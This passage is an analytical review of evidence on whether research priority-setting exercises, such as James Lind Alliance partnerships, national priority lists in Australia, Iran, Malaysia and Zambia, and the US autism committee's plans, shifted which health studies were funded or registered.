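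Eighteen of the 23 questions (78%) had each been the main aim of at least one study, as had nine of the Top 10. These rates are several times Tatum's 17%, and the difference in method must explain part of the gap. Bish and colleagues searched for every grant, while Tatum probably relied on what people had reported. Childhood cancer also has many committed charities, so the rates for other conditions would probably be lower even with an equally thorough search.

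But the high rate is not evidence that the list influenced funding. Bish and colleagues counted grants from January 2020 onward, and the partnership only opened its survey to collect questions that year, so some of the grants were awarded before the list existed. The questions are also so broad that all 452 studies matched at least one. The top priority, finding effective and kinder treatments, covered 365 studies (81%) with £94 million of funding, and 85% of those studies were laboratory or other pre-clinical work.

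The search found no funded study of how to make hospital a better experience, with better food, internet, toys and visiting. This priority ranked sixth in the Top 10 and first among the children who took part. The search also found no funding for research on the move from child to adult services, the emotional wellbeing of staff, the long-term effects of additional medicines such as antibiotics and painkillers, or life with a Hickman line, a tube that stays in a vein for months. The search was thorough, so these gaps probably mean that there was little or no funding to find. However, eight funders declined to take part, others did not reply, and the study left out grants for infrastructure.

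The partnership's follow-up meeting suggests why the gaps persist. Representatives of 16 funders attended, and what they believed their organisations were funding largely matched what they thought should be funded, so they may have seen little reason to change their portfolios. They agreed to commission the mapping, which gives them figures to discuss.

Bish and colleagues know of few similar audits. The ones they cite, on palliative care and myalgic encephalomyelitis (chronic fatigue syndrome), found some alignment but only limited evidence that research reflected the priorities. They welcome NIHR's rolling call for JLA topics, which should also make future awards easier to trace.

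*Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland* reports that a research network has addressed most of its original 2015 priorities in multi-centre studies, some of which have changed national guidelines. The article gives no count. The 2015 list came from a Delphi exercise among the network's clinicians, and only the new list, drawn up in 2024, used the JLA method. The article acknowledges that the clinicians who set the first list may have had research agendas of their own. High uptake is unsurprising because the same network chose the questions and organised the studies, though the list may have helped get many hospitals to study the same thing at once.

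### Rank and wording

Tatum also found that questions nearer the top of a list were more likely to lead to funded research. Questions that named the patients, intervention, comparison and outcome, the four parts of a standard trial question, were also more likely to do so.

The link with rank could mean that the lists work as intended. Partnerships promote their first priority hardest, and a funder with money for one study may start at the top. But the same link would appear if patients and clinicians tended to rank topics highly that funders already liked, and the children's cancer figures show that this can happen. The table, calculated from the counts in Bish and colleagues, compares the Top 10 with the other 13 questions that reached the workshop. A study counts towards each question it addressed as a main or secondary aim.

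| | Top 10 | Ranked 11th to 23rd |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10 | 13 |
| Questions with at least one study | 9 (90%) | 9 (69%) |
| Median number of studies per question | 11 | 2 |

The Top 10 did much better than the priorities that narrowly missed the list. But the count includes grants made before the workshop, when no funder could have known the ranking. Some of the advantage also surely reflects what charities have always supported, since research on treatments, causes and relapse would have dominated childhood cancer funding under any list. The pattern didn't hold in palliative care, where the top priority, on care outside working hours, came ninth of 11 for direct funding in a 2023 update of a mapping by the charity Marie Curie, summarised by Bish and colleagues.

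The finding about wording is easier to explain. *Top 10 priorities for research on mild moderate hearing loss* (Chapman, 2015) lists hearing loss priorities from the workshop. One is whether programming hearing aids with real-world sounds, instead of tones or beeps, makes them more effective. A researcher could start designing that trial right away. Another is how well hearing tests reflect people's everyday hearing. That question is equally reasonable, but someone must first decide what "everyday hearing" means and how to measure it.

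Loose matching should favour vague questions, since more studies fit them. Tatum found the opposite, which makes the result more credible. Even so, rewriting every priority as a trial question might not raise a partnership's success rate. The precise questions may have come from fields where researchers already had a trial in mind, and rewriting a vague question would not supply the team or the earlier studies that a funder wants to see. Staley and Crowe report that some partnerships that used the four-part format found their questions were still too broad to research without further work. A partnership that kept only trial-ready questions would also lose many of the things patients ask about, such as the food in children's wards.

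Some of Tatum's associations may be due to chance. Besides rank and the four-part format, Tatum looked at the number of words, the number of questions within a priority, and the 21 health categories and eight broad types of research in a standard UK classification. If Tatum tested each feature against both outcomes, that makes about 66 tests, and around three would be significant at the usual 5% level even if no feature were related to either outcome. Tatum reports nearly 20 significant results, too many for chance to explain them all. But most concern health categories, and these are the least trustworthy. All ten questions on a list usually share a health category, a sponsoring charity and a record-keeper, so one diligent charity could make a whole health category look successful.

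Only one type of research, the evaluation of treatments, was positively linked to funding. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 16 tests. But this one fits the finding about wording, because questions in the four-part format are mostly about treatments, so the two results probably reflect the same pattern. Priorities that contained a single question were more likely to lead to translational work, but 93% of all priorities did, so the comparison depends on the other 7%, about 40 priorities.

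The link between rank and funding is stronger evidence than the other links. Every list has a first question and a tenth, so differences between lists in age, field or record-keeping affect all ranks about equally. The link could still arise if partnerships keep closer track of their top priorities, and Tatum doesn't report its size. Researchers repeating the analysis could check how much funding each topic received in the years before the workshop. If the top-ranked topics were already ahead by the same margin, the ranking made no difference to their funding.

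## Comparisons of registered trials with stated priorities

The counts described so far come from taking a list of questions and looking for studies on each one. An evaluator can also start with all the trials in a field and compare their topics with what patients and clinicians say they want, to measure how well the two align. Trial registries suit this purpose because they include ongoing and unpublished trials.

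### The mismatch that prompted the James Lind Alliance

The best-known comparison predates the JLA and helped lead to its creation. *Relation between agendas of the research community and the research consumer* (Tallon, Chard and Dieppe, 2000) examined research on treatments for osteoarthritis of the knee. A search for published and unpublished studies found that 59% concerned drugs, 26% surgery, and about 15% everything else, including physiotherapy, exercise and advice. In a postal survey, 24 of 67 respondents (36%) gave knee replacement as their top research priority, and 14 (21%) chose education and advice.

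The figures do not clearly show that patients want fewer drug trials, although people often cite this work as proof that they do. The most popular choice was knee replacement, and surgery already accounted for a quarter of the studies. The case for a mismatch rests more on education and advice, which one respondent in five put first but which shared the remaining 15% of studies with every other treatment. With only 67 respondents, the true figure for education and advice could be anywhere from about 11% to 31%. First choices also do not show how patients would divide a research budget, since someone who puts knee replacement first may still think that drugs need more trials. Tallon, Chard and Dieppe (2000), in *Consumer involvement in research is essential*, a letter on a survey of 112 people with the condition, added that patients used a wider range of treatments than the research literature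 suggests.

How funders choose trials may be part of the explanation. *Descriptive survey of non-commercial randomised controlled trials in the United Kingdom, 1980-2002* (Chalmers, Rounding and Lock, 2003) identified 1,464 trials. The National Health Service (NHS) and the health departments were the main funders of 770, medical research charities of 371, and the government-backed Medical Research Council of 323. The council and the charities mostly used responsive funding, while most of the NHS trials were commissioned.

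The responsive funders mainly supported drug trials, and cancer was their most common subject. The NHS trials covered a wider range of conditions and treatments, including psychological therapy, staff training and service organisation, which the other funders seldom tested. Chalmers and colleagues thought this was probably because the NHS had sought out under-researched areas while the others had followed researchers' interests. That is plausible, but the funders also differed in other ways that may explain the focus on cancer. Cancer charities have large budgets for cancer research, and until the late 1990s the council had a separate budget for cancer trials.

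Of the 615 trials that the NHS and the Department of Health funded from 1991 to 2002, 514 (84%) came from programmes that stopped commissioning between 1999 and 2002, partly because of an NHS reorganisation. The loss of these programmes could have moved the mix of British trials away from what patients wanted just as the JLA was starting, for reasons unrelated to any priority list.

The survey itself seems to have had some influence. Chalmers and colleagues report that it informed a Medical Research Council review, which recommended that the council do more to encourage trials of psychological therapies and service organisation. A funder may be less likely to ignore a table of its own past awards than a list of questions chosen by other people.

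### Drugs in patients' priorities and in UK trials

Crowe and colleagues tested whether the mismatch in knee osteoarthritis also occurred in other conditions. They took 149 priorities from the 14 PSPs completed between April 2007 and March 2013, on subjects including asthma, schizophrenia, cleft lip and pressure ulcers, and found 126 mentions of treatments. For comparison, they drew a random sample of 1,682 trials from a WHO platform that pools the world's trial registries. The trials were registered from 2003 to 2012 and recruited in the UK; 879 were non-commercial and 803 commercial.

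| Type of treatment | JLA priorities | Non-commercial trials | Commercial trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, vaccines and biological products | 18% (23) | 37% (397) | 86% (689) |
| Surgery, radiotherapy, devices and diagnostics | 23% (29) | 31% (332) | 11% (89) |
| Education, psychological and physical therapies, exercise, diet, social care, service delivery, mixed and other | 59% (74) | 32% (340) | 3% (20) |
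| Treatments mentioned | 126 | 1,069 | 798 |

These figures come from the article's erratum. In the original table, the non-commercial column added up to only 1,036 because its third row listed 307 treatments instead of 340.

The 86% figure, though the most quoted, is the least useful here because companies test products they can sell, and a Top 10 gives them no reason to pay for trials of physiotherapy. Priority lists have a better chance of influencing public and charitable funders, so the relevant comparison is between 18% and 37%.

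That gap is the problem the partnerships were meant to solve, and it can't show whether their lists worked. The sample of trials starts in January 2003, more than four years before the first of the 14 partnerships finished, and stops in December 2012, five months after the tinnitus partnership's final workshop. Trials take years to design and fund, so hardly any of those in the sample could have been a response to a list. The table would look much the same even if funders had gone on to fund all 149 priorities. Crowe and colleagues say that nobody could expect the priorities to show up in research done at the same time.

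### Reasons the gap may be smaller than it looks

Some of the gap comes from the sorting rules. Crowe and colleagues put priorities that named no specific treatment under "other", in the third row of the table. Their example is a question about which treatments could reduce weight gain in schizophrenia, which a drug trial might well answer. Trials nearly always name their treatment, so the rule inflates that row for the priority lists but hardly at all for the trials. Dropping the vague priorities would close the gap with non-commercial trials only if they made up 64 of the row's 74 mentions, which is hard to believe. If they were really questions about drugs and were counted that way, 24 would be enough.

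The lists also covered a narrower range of conditions than the trial sample. Only one of their 14 conditions was a cancer, while the sample included UK trials on any condition. Cancer research tests many drugs, whereas few people would look for a drug to treat a cleft lip. Comparing the lists with trials on the same 14 conditions would show how much of the gap is due to the difference in conditions.

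A subtler problem is that partnerships discard questions that existing research has already answered. If researchers have spent decades testing drugs, more of the drug questions will have answers, and more of the remaining questions will be about other treatments. A Top 10 is a list of gaps, so there is no reason why a country's research as a whole should have the same make-up. Crocker and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared JLA priorities from 2016 to 2020 with UK research spending in 2018. Mental health and musculoskeletal conditions had a much larger share of the priorities than of the money, and cancer and infection had a much smaller one. The team took this as a sign that partnerships concentrate on unmet need.

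Treatment type is also a crude measure of whether a trial addresses what patients asked. In Crowe's table, an exercise trial would improve the match and a drug trial would worsen it, even if patients had wanted only the drug trial. Chalmers and colleagues point out that companies have little interest in testing inexpensive drugs such as aspirin, or in comparing one established drug regimen with another, so some non-commercial drug trials test what industry does not. Finer categories would help but are harder to apply. When Crocker and colleagues had pairs of people classify priorities independently, the two people in a pair often disagreed, especially about what kind of research a question called for.

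### What a registry leaves out

Trial registries mostly hold trials, but many priorities call for other kinds of research. In the National Elf Service's *(Mis)alliances in treatment research priorities*, mental health researcher Lucy Simons makes this point about Crowe's comparison and suggests that NIHR's own records might have contained more non-drug research. Registries can leave out a large share of research. In a review of dialysis research discussed below, about nine in ten studies, both published and funded, were observational, meaning researchers recorded what happened to patients without assigning them a treatment.

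Researchers also fail to register some of their trials. Mongin, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Prospective Registration of Trials*, examined 1,093 rheumatology trials published from 2009 to 2022 and found that 12% were never registered and another 30% were registered late. Of the drug trials, 71% were registered on time, compared with 49% of the rest. Trials of education, care delivery and spa or wellness treatments were among the least likely to be registered on time. Late registration has little effect on a comparison like Crowe's, because the trial still appears in the registry. But education trials are probably also more likely than drug trials to go unregistered, in which case the true share of drugs in non-commercial trials was somewhat below 37%.

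Better registration can be mistaken for a change in what researchers study. Suppose researchers run 100 drug trials and 100 other trials in each of two periods. They register 90 of the drug trials each time, but 60 of the others in the first period and 90 in the second. The share of drug trials in the registry falls from 60% to 50%, although the research has not changed. Any comparison over time runs this risk, because registration has improved a good deal. In rheumatology, Mongin and colleagues found that on-time registration rose by about three percentage points a year. *Towards full clinical trial registration and results publication*, a Swiss study of trials approved by an ethics committee from 2016 to 2020, found that researchers had registered 90% of those without an industry sponsor and 96% of those with one.

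Even with better coverage, trial registries will not show why funders chose the trials they did. A registry entry lists the condition, treatment, planned number of participants, outcomes, and funder, but not where the question came from or which proposals the funder turned down to pay for the trial.

### National priorities in Australia and Iran

Governments also set priorities, usually by naming diseases rather than research questions. Australia had nine National Health Priority Areas, meant to steer both health services and clinical research. In *Australian clinical trial activity and burden of disease*, Lam, Lord and colleagues (2015) compared each area's share of trials with its share of the disease burden, measured in years of healthy life lost to illness and early death. They used 5,143 trials registered from 2008 to 2012 that planned to recruit in Australia. Dementia, for instance,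 caused 3.6% of the burden, so a proportional share would have been 185 trials. There were 65, or 35% of that number.

| Priority area | Share of disease burden | Trials, as % of expected | Planned participants, as % of expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 19.0% | 89% | 94% |
| Cardiovascular health | 18.0% | 70% | 133% |
| Mental health | 13.3% | 101% | 62% |
| Obesity | 7.5% | 51% | 19% |
| Injury | 7.0% | 38% | 74% |
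| Diabetes | 5.5% | 100% | 141% |
| Arthritis and musculoskeletal conditions | 4.0% | 199% | 113% |
| Dementia | 3.6% | 35% | 28% |
| Asthma | 2.4% | 55% | 51% |

Obesity, dementia and asthma have fewer trials and fewer trial participants than expected. For other areas, the result depends on the measure. Cardiovascular research has fewer trials than expected but more participants, while mental health research has more trials but fewer participants. Lam and colleagues don't treat the expected numbers as targets, since some conditions may need other kinds of research more than they need trials.

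The nine priority areas together received 59% of the trials but caused about 73% of the disease burden. Other conditions received 41% of the trials and caused 27% of the burden, so they had nearly twice as many trials for each year of healthy life lost. One would expect the opposite if the priorities had steered research. But the study did not cover an earlier period for comparison, and the nine areas might have received an even smaller share of trials if they had not been named priorities.

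Iran's Ministry of Health drew up national research priorities with 40 medical universities in 2008 and published them in 2010 for the years 2009 to 2013. Fakhri, Mohammadi and colleagues (2024), in *Iran's research prioritization*, matched trials in the national registry to ten priorities on infectious diseases and ten on other conditions. Unlike the British and Australian comparisons, theirs also covered the five years before the priorities.

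| | Trials started 2004–2008 | Trials started 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease trials | 64 | 243 |
| of which on a priority | 40 (62.5%) | 137 (56.4%) |
| Trials on other conditions | 648 | 4,024 |
| of which on a priority | 211 (32.6%) | 1,322 (32.8%) |

The number of studies on the priorities rose from 251 to 1,459, but nearly all of that rise reflects the growth in registered trials of every kind. The share of trials on the priorities fell slightly for infectious diseases and stayed level for the rest.

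The infectious disease result is weak, because with only 64 early trials a real rise of several points could have gone unnoticed. For other conditions, the numbers are large enough to make a rise of more than about four points unlikely, provided that the early trials are typical. They may not be, because the registry opened in 2008 and trials from 2004 to 2007 appear only if researchers registered them retrospectively. Some of the later trials started in 2009, before the list was published.

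Although the totals were steady, the shares of trials on individual priorities changed a lot. Hospital-acquired infections rose from 9% to 23% of infectious disease trials and antimicrobial resistance from 3% to 13%, while leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease, fell from 19% to 3%. Only five trials in five years were about tobacco. Fakhri and colleagues list leishmaniasis as the tenth priority in one place and the first in another, so their figures can't show whether a priority's rank mattered.

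Fakhri and colleagues blame poor communication and broad topics with no plan for turning them into studies. They contrast the list with COVID-19, on which researchers registered 739 trials in three and a half years. But a pandemic attracts money and creates urgency without a priority list, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of lists. The breadth of the topics is a better explanation, because a cardiologist who learns that cardiovascular disease is a national priority has no reason to do anything differently.

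### Dialysis trials, question by question

*Assessing the extent to which current clinical research is consistent with patient priorities* (Jun, Manns and colleagues, 2015) makes a closer comparison by matching each trial to a specific question about people on or nearing dialysis. The questions were the Top 10 from a Canadian exercise that used the JLA method, with 317 people in the survey and 34 in the workshop. Two reviewers separately compared the Top 10 with 315 randomised trials registered worldwide from 2010 to 2013, and agreed almost every time.

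Only 71 trials (22.5%) addressed any of the ten priorities. The share was similar among papers in leading journals (17.4% of 1,116) and studies funded by public and kidney research funders in four countries (21.4% of 70). Four priorities received almost no attention in any of the three groups: itching, access to transplants, the psychological and social effects of kidney failure, and the effects of dietary restrictions. None of the 70 funded studies addressed these four.

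These percentages are far below those for children's cancer, partly because the dialysis questions were narrower and partly because Jun and colleagues were stricter about what counted as a match. For example, heart health is on the list, but they did not count a study of whether heart disease is linked to cognitive function in dialysis patients, because it didn't address how to keep patients' hearts healthy.

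Like Crowe's comparison, this one describes the situation before the Top 10, published in 2014, could have had any effect. It is a better baseline, though, because it covers one condition and records whether a trial addresses the question, not just whether it tests a drug.

### What a later comparison would have to find

Repeating Crowe's comparison with trials registered after 2015 would allow time for the 14 lists to have had an effect. The repeat should use the same lists, because the JLA has since widened its scope beyond treatments, and changing the lists could by itself close or open the gap. The kinds of treatment people ask about may not have changed much, however. Crocker, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Overarching Priorities for Health and Care Research in the United Kingdom*, grouped 515 priorities from 2016 to 2020 into themes. The themes on the benefits and risks of particular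 kinds of treatment contain 152 entries, of which 28 (18%) concern drugs or cell and gene therapies. The share in the earlier lists was the same, but this is partly luck because the categories differ. Including the 76 entries that ask for the best treatment in general would lower the newer share to 12%.

The main trial figure to track is the 37% of non-commercial trials that tested drugs. With samples as large as Crowe's, a fall to 35% could easily be chance, and the share would have to fall to about 33% or below before chance became an unlikely explanation. The researchers would also need to check registrations against funders' or ethics committees' records, because an apparent rise in non-drug trials could reflect better registration rather than more trials.

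Such a fall could still have other causes. For example, NIHR might have put more money into commissioned research, which, judging by Chalmers and colleagues, would probably bring in more non-drug trials. One check is to compare the 14 conditions with others that had no partnership. If the share of drugs fell by eight points in the 14 conditions and by six points elsewhere, at most two points could be due to the lists. Another is to compare when trials shifted. The asthma partnership finished in 2007 and the tinnitus one in 2012, so if lists change research, trials of asthma should have shifted some years before trials of tinnitus.

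If the search by Jun and colleagues were repeated with a similar number of dialysis trials, about 29% would need to address the Top 10 priorities, up from 22.5%, to rule out chance. The four neglected priorities might show a change more clearly, since there were almost no trials on itching, for example, and even a handful would be a noticeable increase.

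## Funding portfolios followed after national and disease-wide exercises

A portfolio analysis shows how a field divides its money by adding up, for each topic, every grant that a group of funders made in a year. Trial registries can't show this because they seldom record what a study costs.

Comparing funding portfolios from before and after a priority list appeared shows whether money moved towards the priorities. Each topic's share of funding matters more than the amount, as it did with Iran's trials.

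The rules for sorting grants can substantially change how much funding each research area appears to receive. A study of seizures in autistic adults could count as research on biology, adult life or accompanying conditions. In a 2026 dashboard, Autism Speaks, a US charity, used two systems to sort the autism grants that three federal agencies made in 2024. When each grant could have only one label, 54% of the money went to biology and to genetic and environmental factors. When a grant could have several labels, 74% went to grants that involved basic research, which the second system also defines more broadly. A campaigner who thinks funders neglect services could cite the 74% figure, while a funder could cite 54% for the same grants.

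Portfolios also change slowly because most grants run for several years. A funder that adopts a new list of priorities can redirect only the money it has not already promised to existing projects.

### Malaysia's research on access and quality of care

In 2011 Malaysia's Ministry of Health set research priorities to go with the country's next five-year development plan. In *Research funding impact and priority setting*, Fun, Sararaks and colleagues (2019) examined the projects the ministry's research agency then funded under one group of these priorities, health care access and quality. They found 67 funded from 2011 to 2015, of which 50 were complete and 17 still under way.

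To see whether the money had gone where people wanted it, they asked researchers, officials, health workers and others to divide 100% among five topics by importance. They treated the average of the 144 replies as the intended allocation.

| Topic | Projects | Share of the money | Share respondents wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service delivery | 29 | 33.5% | 25.7% |
| Health economics | 16 | 31.8% | 19.8% |
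| Governance | 4 | 19.2% | 18.4% |
| Health workforce | 15 | 10.8% | 18.6% |
| Information and technology | 3 | 4.6% | 17.4% |

Matching the two columns would have meant moving about a fifth of the money, most of it from health economics to information and technology. But the survey took place in November 2016, after the agency had awarded the grants, so the funders could not have followed it. Averaging also pulls the answers towards an even split. If half the respondents wanted to give a topic 40% and the other half 0%, the average would be 20%, which none of them wanted.

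Fun and colleagues think service delivery and health economics received the most money because the 2011 exercise had listed many priorities in those areas. If so, the agency followed its own list, and the mismatch is between its funding and what people considered priorities five years later. Fun and colleagues don't report how many priorities each topic had in 2011 or how the agency divided its money before then, so their figures can't confirm or rule out this explanation.

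The projects seem to have been useful. Of the 50 completed projects, 48 contributed to policy-making in some way, but only 18 supported an actual decision or policy. The other 30 led to contact with policymakers or helped to set a future agenda, which is much easier to achieve. The project teams supplied this information themselves and had an interest in a good result. However, half of the projects had finished within about six months of the assessment, so some may have influenced decisions later.

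The ministry's researchers could thus produce useful work even if the money wasn't divided as respondents wanted, because usefulness and the division of funding are separate measures. If the agency had spent everything on service delivery and officials had used every study, its record on usefulness would have been perfect, but four of the five topics would have received nothing. A funder could also match the desired shares exactly while paying for studies that no official reads.

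The figure of 48 out of 50 also does not show that setting priorities made the research more useful. Fun and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare these projects with research outside the priorities. The agency belongs to the health ministry, so its researchers already had close links to health policymakers, and officials might have used their work just as much without a priority list.

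### Zambia's repeated exercises

Zambia has set health research priorities several times, with far less money to spend on them. In *Health research priority setting in Zambia*, Chanda-Kapata, Ngosa and colleagues (2016) reviewed published and unpublished reports on the exercises held from 1998 to 2015. The table shows what they could learn about the research that followed.

| Exercise | What followed |
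|---|---|
| National exercise, 1998 | The organisers told funders about the list, but money was mainly available for tuberculosis, malaria and HIV |
| National Science and Technology Council, every year since 2007 | The council invites proposals on the listed topics and has money for them; the number of projects is unknown |
| Health ministry programmes, 2010 | Some research on malaria, tuberculosis, maternal health and health systems received funding |
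| Sexual and reproductive health, 2010–2011 | No information on funding |
| Maternal, newborn and child health, 2011 | One proposal received funding |

The 2011 exercise, which the ministry ran with WHO using the CHNRI method, is the most instructive. It produced ten questions on how to deliver care, such as how to increase the share of women who give birth in a health facility. The agency behind the exercise had money for research on these questions, but it funded only one proposal because researchers did not meet the requirements of this kind of study. A shortage of money therefore can't explain every failure, since researchers must also be able to write good enough proposals.

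After the 2010 exercise, the ministry and outside partners chose several evaluations from the list, using money from the British government's aid department. One tested whether packs of supplies for mothers would encourage more women to give birth in health facilities. Another tested whether giving patients several months' supply of HIV drugs at a time would relieve crowded clinics. Because the partners worked from the list, this is better evidence of influence than finding later that a study matches a listed topic. But the list was a long compilation of what every health programme wanted, and the secretariat had not narrowed it down, so partners who already had a project in mind could probably have found something on it that fitted.

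Chanda-Kapata and colleagues conclude that exercises run from within the country, such as the science council's, led to more research than those that outsiders started. That may be true, but they could not verify how many projects the council had funded. The council's exercise also differs from the others because it takes place every year and ends in a call for proposals with a budget. Those features might work equally well if a foreign agency ran the exercise.

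In *Evaluating health research priority-setting in low-income countries*, Kapiriri, Schuster-Wallace and Chanda-Kapata (2018) analysed 28 interviews from 2015 and 2016 with people involved in priority-setting, mostly officials and university researchers. All 28 described the shortage of domestic research money as a critical problem. Twenty-four felt strongly that priorities attached to outside money displaced the country's own, and most research donors were foreign. Twelve doubted that setting priorities was worthwhile without money to act on them, and one called it a "futile exercise".

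Some of the obstacles would have been easy to remove. Ten respondents said the priorities had hardly circulated beyond the people who took part. One had heard that the ministry had set priorities but had never been told what they were. Nobody was tracking whether research across the country addressed the priorities.

These interviews explain why the lists had little effect, but the size of that effect can't be measured because neither evaluation breaks down research spending before and after any of the exercises. Such a breakdown would also be hard to interpret, since funders influence the lists too. One respondent said that when money is short "we tend to move towards what partners think are priorities for themselves". Zambia's 2018 national list has nearly 300 priorities, and about half concern HIV, malaria and tuberculosis, the diseases that donors had been willing to fund since the first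 exercise. These are also among the country's most serious health problems, so the list may be sensible. But if research in Zambia were later found to match the list well, donors' preferences could account for much of the match.

Malaysia and Zambia are unusual in having any evaluation. McGregor, Henderson and Kaldor (2014), in *How Are Health Research Priorities Set in Low and Middle Income Countries?*, reviewed reports on 91 exercises and found no evidence for 71 of them (78%) of a strategy for implementing the priorities or checking on them later. Few of the rest described concrete steps. They concluded that the impact of these exercises could not be assessed.

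The missing evidence for 78% of the exercises doesn't mean that they failed. Organisers tend to publish priorities soon after agreeing on them, when there is nothing yet to report about funding. McGregor and colleagues also covered only reports in English, and the year with the most exercises was 2013, just before their search ended. Still, other details in the review give little reason for optimism. Donors took part in only 15 exercises. In 42, the organisers listed research topics without ranking them, and in 32 they named only broad research areas, which a funder could satisfy without changing what it funds.

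### US autism research since 2008

Autism research in the United States has the kind of record that Malaysia and Zambia lack. The Interagency Autism Coordinating Committee (IACC) advises the federal government on autism, and its members include autistic adults, relatives of autistic people, scientists and officials from agencies that fund research. Congress created the committee in 2000, and a 2006 law required it to write a strategic plan for research and keep the plan up to date. The first plan appeared in 2009.

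Each year the committee's staff ask public and private funders for a list of their autism projects and assign each project to one topic in the plan. The IACC's *Autism Spectrum Disorder Research 2008 Portfolio Analysis Report* provides a baseline from the year before the first plan. The latest official figures go up to 2020 and are in the IACC's *2019-2020 Autism Research Portfolio Analysis Report* (2024). The shares below come from the dollar amounts in the two reports.

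| Topic | 2008 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | $40.6m (18.3%) | $192.3m (45.3%) | $190.3m (45.4%) |
| Genetic and environmental causes | $82.8m (37.3%) | $82.0m (19.3%) | $73.3m (17.5%) |
| Treatments and other interventions | $54.0m (24.3%) | $47.0m (11.1%) | $35.8m (8.6%) |
| Screening and diagnosis | $29.1m (13.1%) | $22.9m (5.4%) | $29.9m (7.1%) |
| Services and supports | $1.7m (0.8%) | $20.7m (4.9%) | $35.3m (8.4%) |
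| Adult life and ageing ("lifespan") | $9.8m (4.4%) | $18.1m (4.3%) | $18.0m (4.3%) |
| Infrastructure and prevalence | no such category | $41.4m (9.8%) | $36.3m (8.7%) |
| Outside the plan's topics | $4.2m (1.9%) | no such category | no such category |
| Total | $222.2m | $424.2m | $418.9m |

Funding nearly doubled, and biology received three-quarters of the increase. Biology's share more than doubled, while the shares for causes and treatments fell by more than half. Part of this shift came from reclassification, because staff moved some projects from treatments to biology when the committee rewrote its objectives for the 2016–2017 plan. But the combined share of those two topics, which the move didn't affect, still rose from 43% to 54%. Biology's share had also reached 32% by 2015, before the reclassification, according to the IACC.

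Most of the rise in services research, from under 1% in 2008 to over 8% in 2020, happened very early. Disability Scoop's *Autism Research Puts Limited Focus On Services, Lifespan Issues* gives the share as 9% in 2011 and 7% in 2012, a dip partly due to a change in how staff counted studies covering several disabilities. The 2020 share was therefore slightly smaller than the 2011 share. The committee's first plan may have prompted the early jump, but the 2008 analysis may also have missed a good deal of services research, because only 13 funders reported projects that year, compared with 30 for 2019 and 2020.

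Lifespan research received the same share of funding in 2020 as in 2008, but that share had fallen to 1% in between. An evaluator comparing only those two years would see no change.

### The 2017 recommendation

The best test of the committee's influence came in 2017, when it asked funders to prioritize treatments, evidence-based services and lifespan issues. It also called for total funding to double from its 2015 level to $685 million by 2020. This required growth of nearly 15% a year, but funding grew by 15% in total from 2016 to 2020 and finished $266 million below the target.

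The mix of research did not follow the recommendation closely either. Funding for treatments was fairly stable until 2017 and then fell, so the previous year's change in sorting can't explain the drop. In *Short report*, Harris, Gilmore and colleagues (2021) looked at federal grants from 2017 to 2019. Services received about 5% of the money and lifespan issues 2.5%, according to *Federal Research Funding and the IACC*, an article from the Organization for Autism Research, a charity. Brittany Hand, one of the researchers, asked in Medical Xpress' *Study shows federal autism research funding doesn't follow* (2021) why the committee should keep making budget recommendations if agencies ignored them.

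Susan Daniels, who directed the office that manages the committee, replied to OAR that the recommendations are only advice and take four to five years to show up in funding. Her point about timing is fair, because continuing projects usually take 70–80% of each year's autism money, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, plans its grants two or more years ahead. Many of the grants that Harris and colleagues examined must have been in preparation before the committee made its recommendation.

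Funding for services rose by 71% in 2020, the year after their study ended. Most of the increase went to projects that put proven treatments to use in community settings, which is very close to what the committee had asked for. An evaluation that stopped in 2019 would have found almost no response.

The second group would also have been too hasty, because funding for treatments fell by $11.1 million in the same year that funding for services rose by $14.6 million. A study of how to deliver a treatment in schools could reasonably go under either heading. Together the two topics grew by only 5%, from $67.6 million to $71.1 million. One year's figures are also noisy, because some funders record the whole cost of a project in its first year and others spread it out. The pandemic may also have disrupted research in 2020.

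Later evidence doesn't suggest that the 2020 rise began a large shift. In its 2021–2023 plan, the committee again called for more money for lifespan issues, treatments and services. The Autism Speaks dashboard shows that basic research still dominated funding in 2024, seven years after the recommendation, while services and support for carers received much smaller shares. It puts biology and causes at 54%, compared with 63% in the official figures for 2020. But the dashboard covers only three agencies and uses AI-assisted sorting, so the difference may not reflect any change in funding.

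The response was weak even though the committee had access to funders. NIH provided 68% of the money in 2020, and its officials sit on the committee, which the director of its mental health institute chaired in 2008. The officials helped write the recommendations, but their agencies did not have to act on them. By contrast, the US research plan for Alzheimer's disease goes to Congress each year with a budget estimate.

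The committee's figures may have been more useful to people seeking money from Congress. The Transmitter's *Autism research funding rises but still falls short of goals* reports that some members of Congress asked for an extra $150 million for 2022 to bring funding closer to the recommendations. A target can help advocates make such requests even if funders miss it by a wide margin, though a request doesn't guarantee funding.

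### Why nearly every autism project matched the plan

Alignment looks much better by the IACC's own measure. Its staff assign each project to a topic and also check whether it fits one of the plan's specific objectives. In 2020, 98% of the money went to projects that did, and every objective had at least one active project. The IACC took this as a sign that funders considered its priorities worthwhile.

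The objectives are too broad to support that conclusion. One of them is to understand the early development, molecular mechanisms and brain circuits that contribute to autism. That objective covered 505 projects and $155 million in 2020, or 37% of all US autism funding. Almost any study of the autistic brain would fit it, even if the researcher had never heard of the plan.

The objectives used to be more demanding. The 2009 plan had 40, and some had a deadline and a budget. One called for at least one efficient diagnostic tool that works in diverse populations, by 2011, at a cost of $5.3 million. When staff compared the plan with the 2008 grants, more than half of the money for biology and for diagnosis fell outside the objectives. The 2016–2017 plan had only 23 objectives, most of them much broader. A large part of the improvement in alignment since 2008 therefore probably came from rewriting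 the priorities, which can raise alignment to nearly 100% without changing what gets funded.

The 2008 comparison also shows that funding can closely match a plan before the plan is published. That year, funders spent $82.8 million on research into causes, and 92% of it matched an objective in the plan the committee later published, as did 95% of spending on lifespan research. The committee had drawn on an analysis of existing grants when it wrote the plan, so many objectives described work that was already under way. Without the 2008 baseline, someone who looked at those grants in 2010 could easily have credited the plan with all of them.

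### Other explanations for the growth in autism funding

Several forces were pushing up autism funding when the committee began its work. *Trends in U.S. Autism Research* (2008), a conference abstract covering 1997 to 2006, describes growth in fundraising and lobbying as unmatched for any other childhood disorder. Recorded rates of autism were also rising. The Congressional Research Service's *The Combating Autism Act* notes that this increased public interest in the causes of autism and demand for treatment and support. Parents who needed help for their children would have pressed for services research whether or not a committee listed it.

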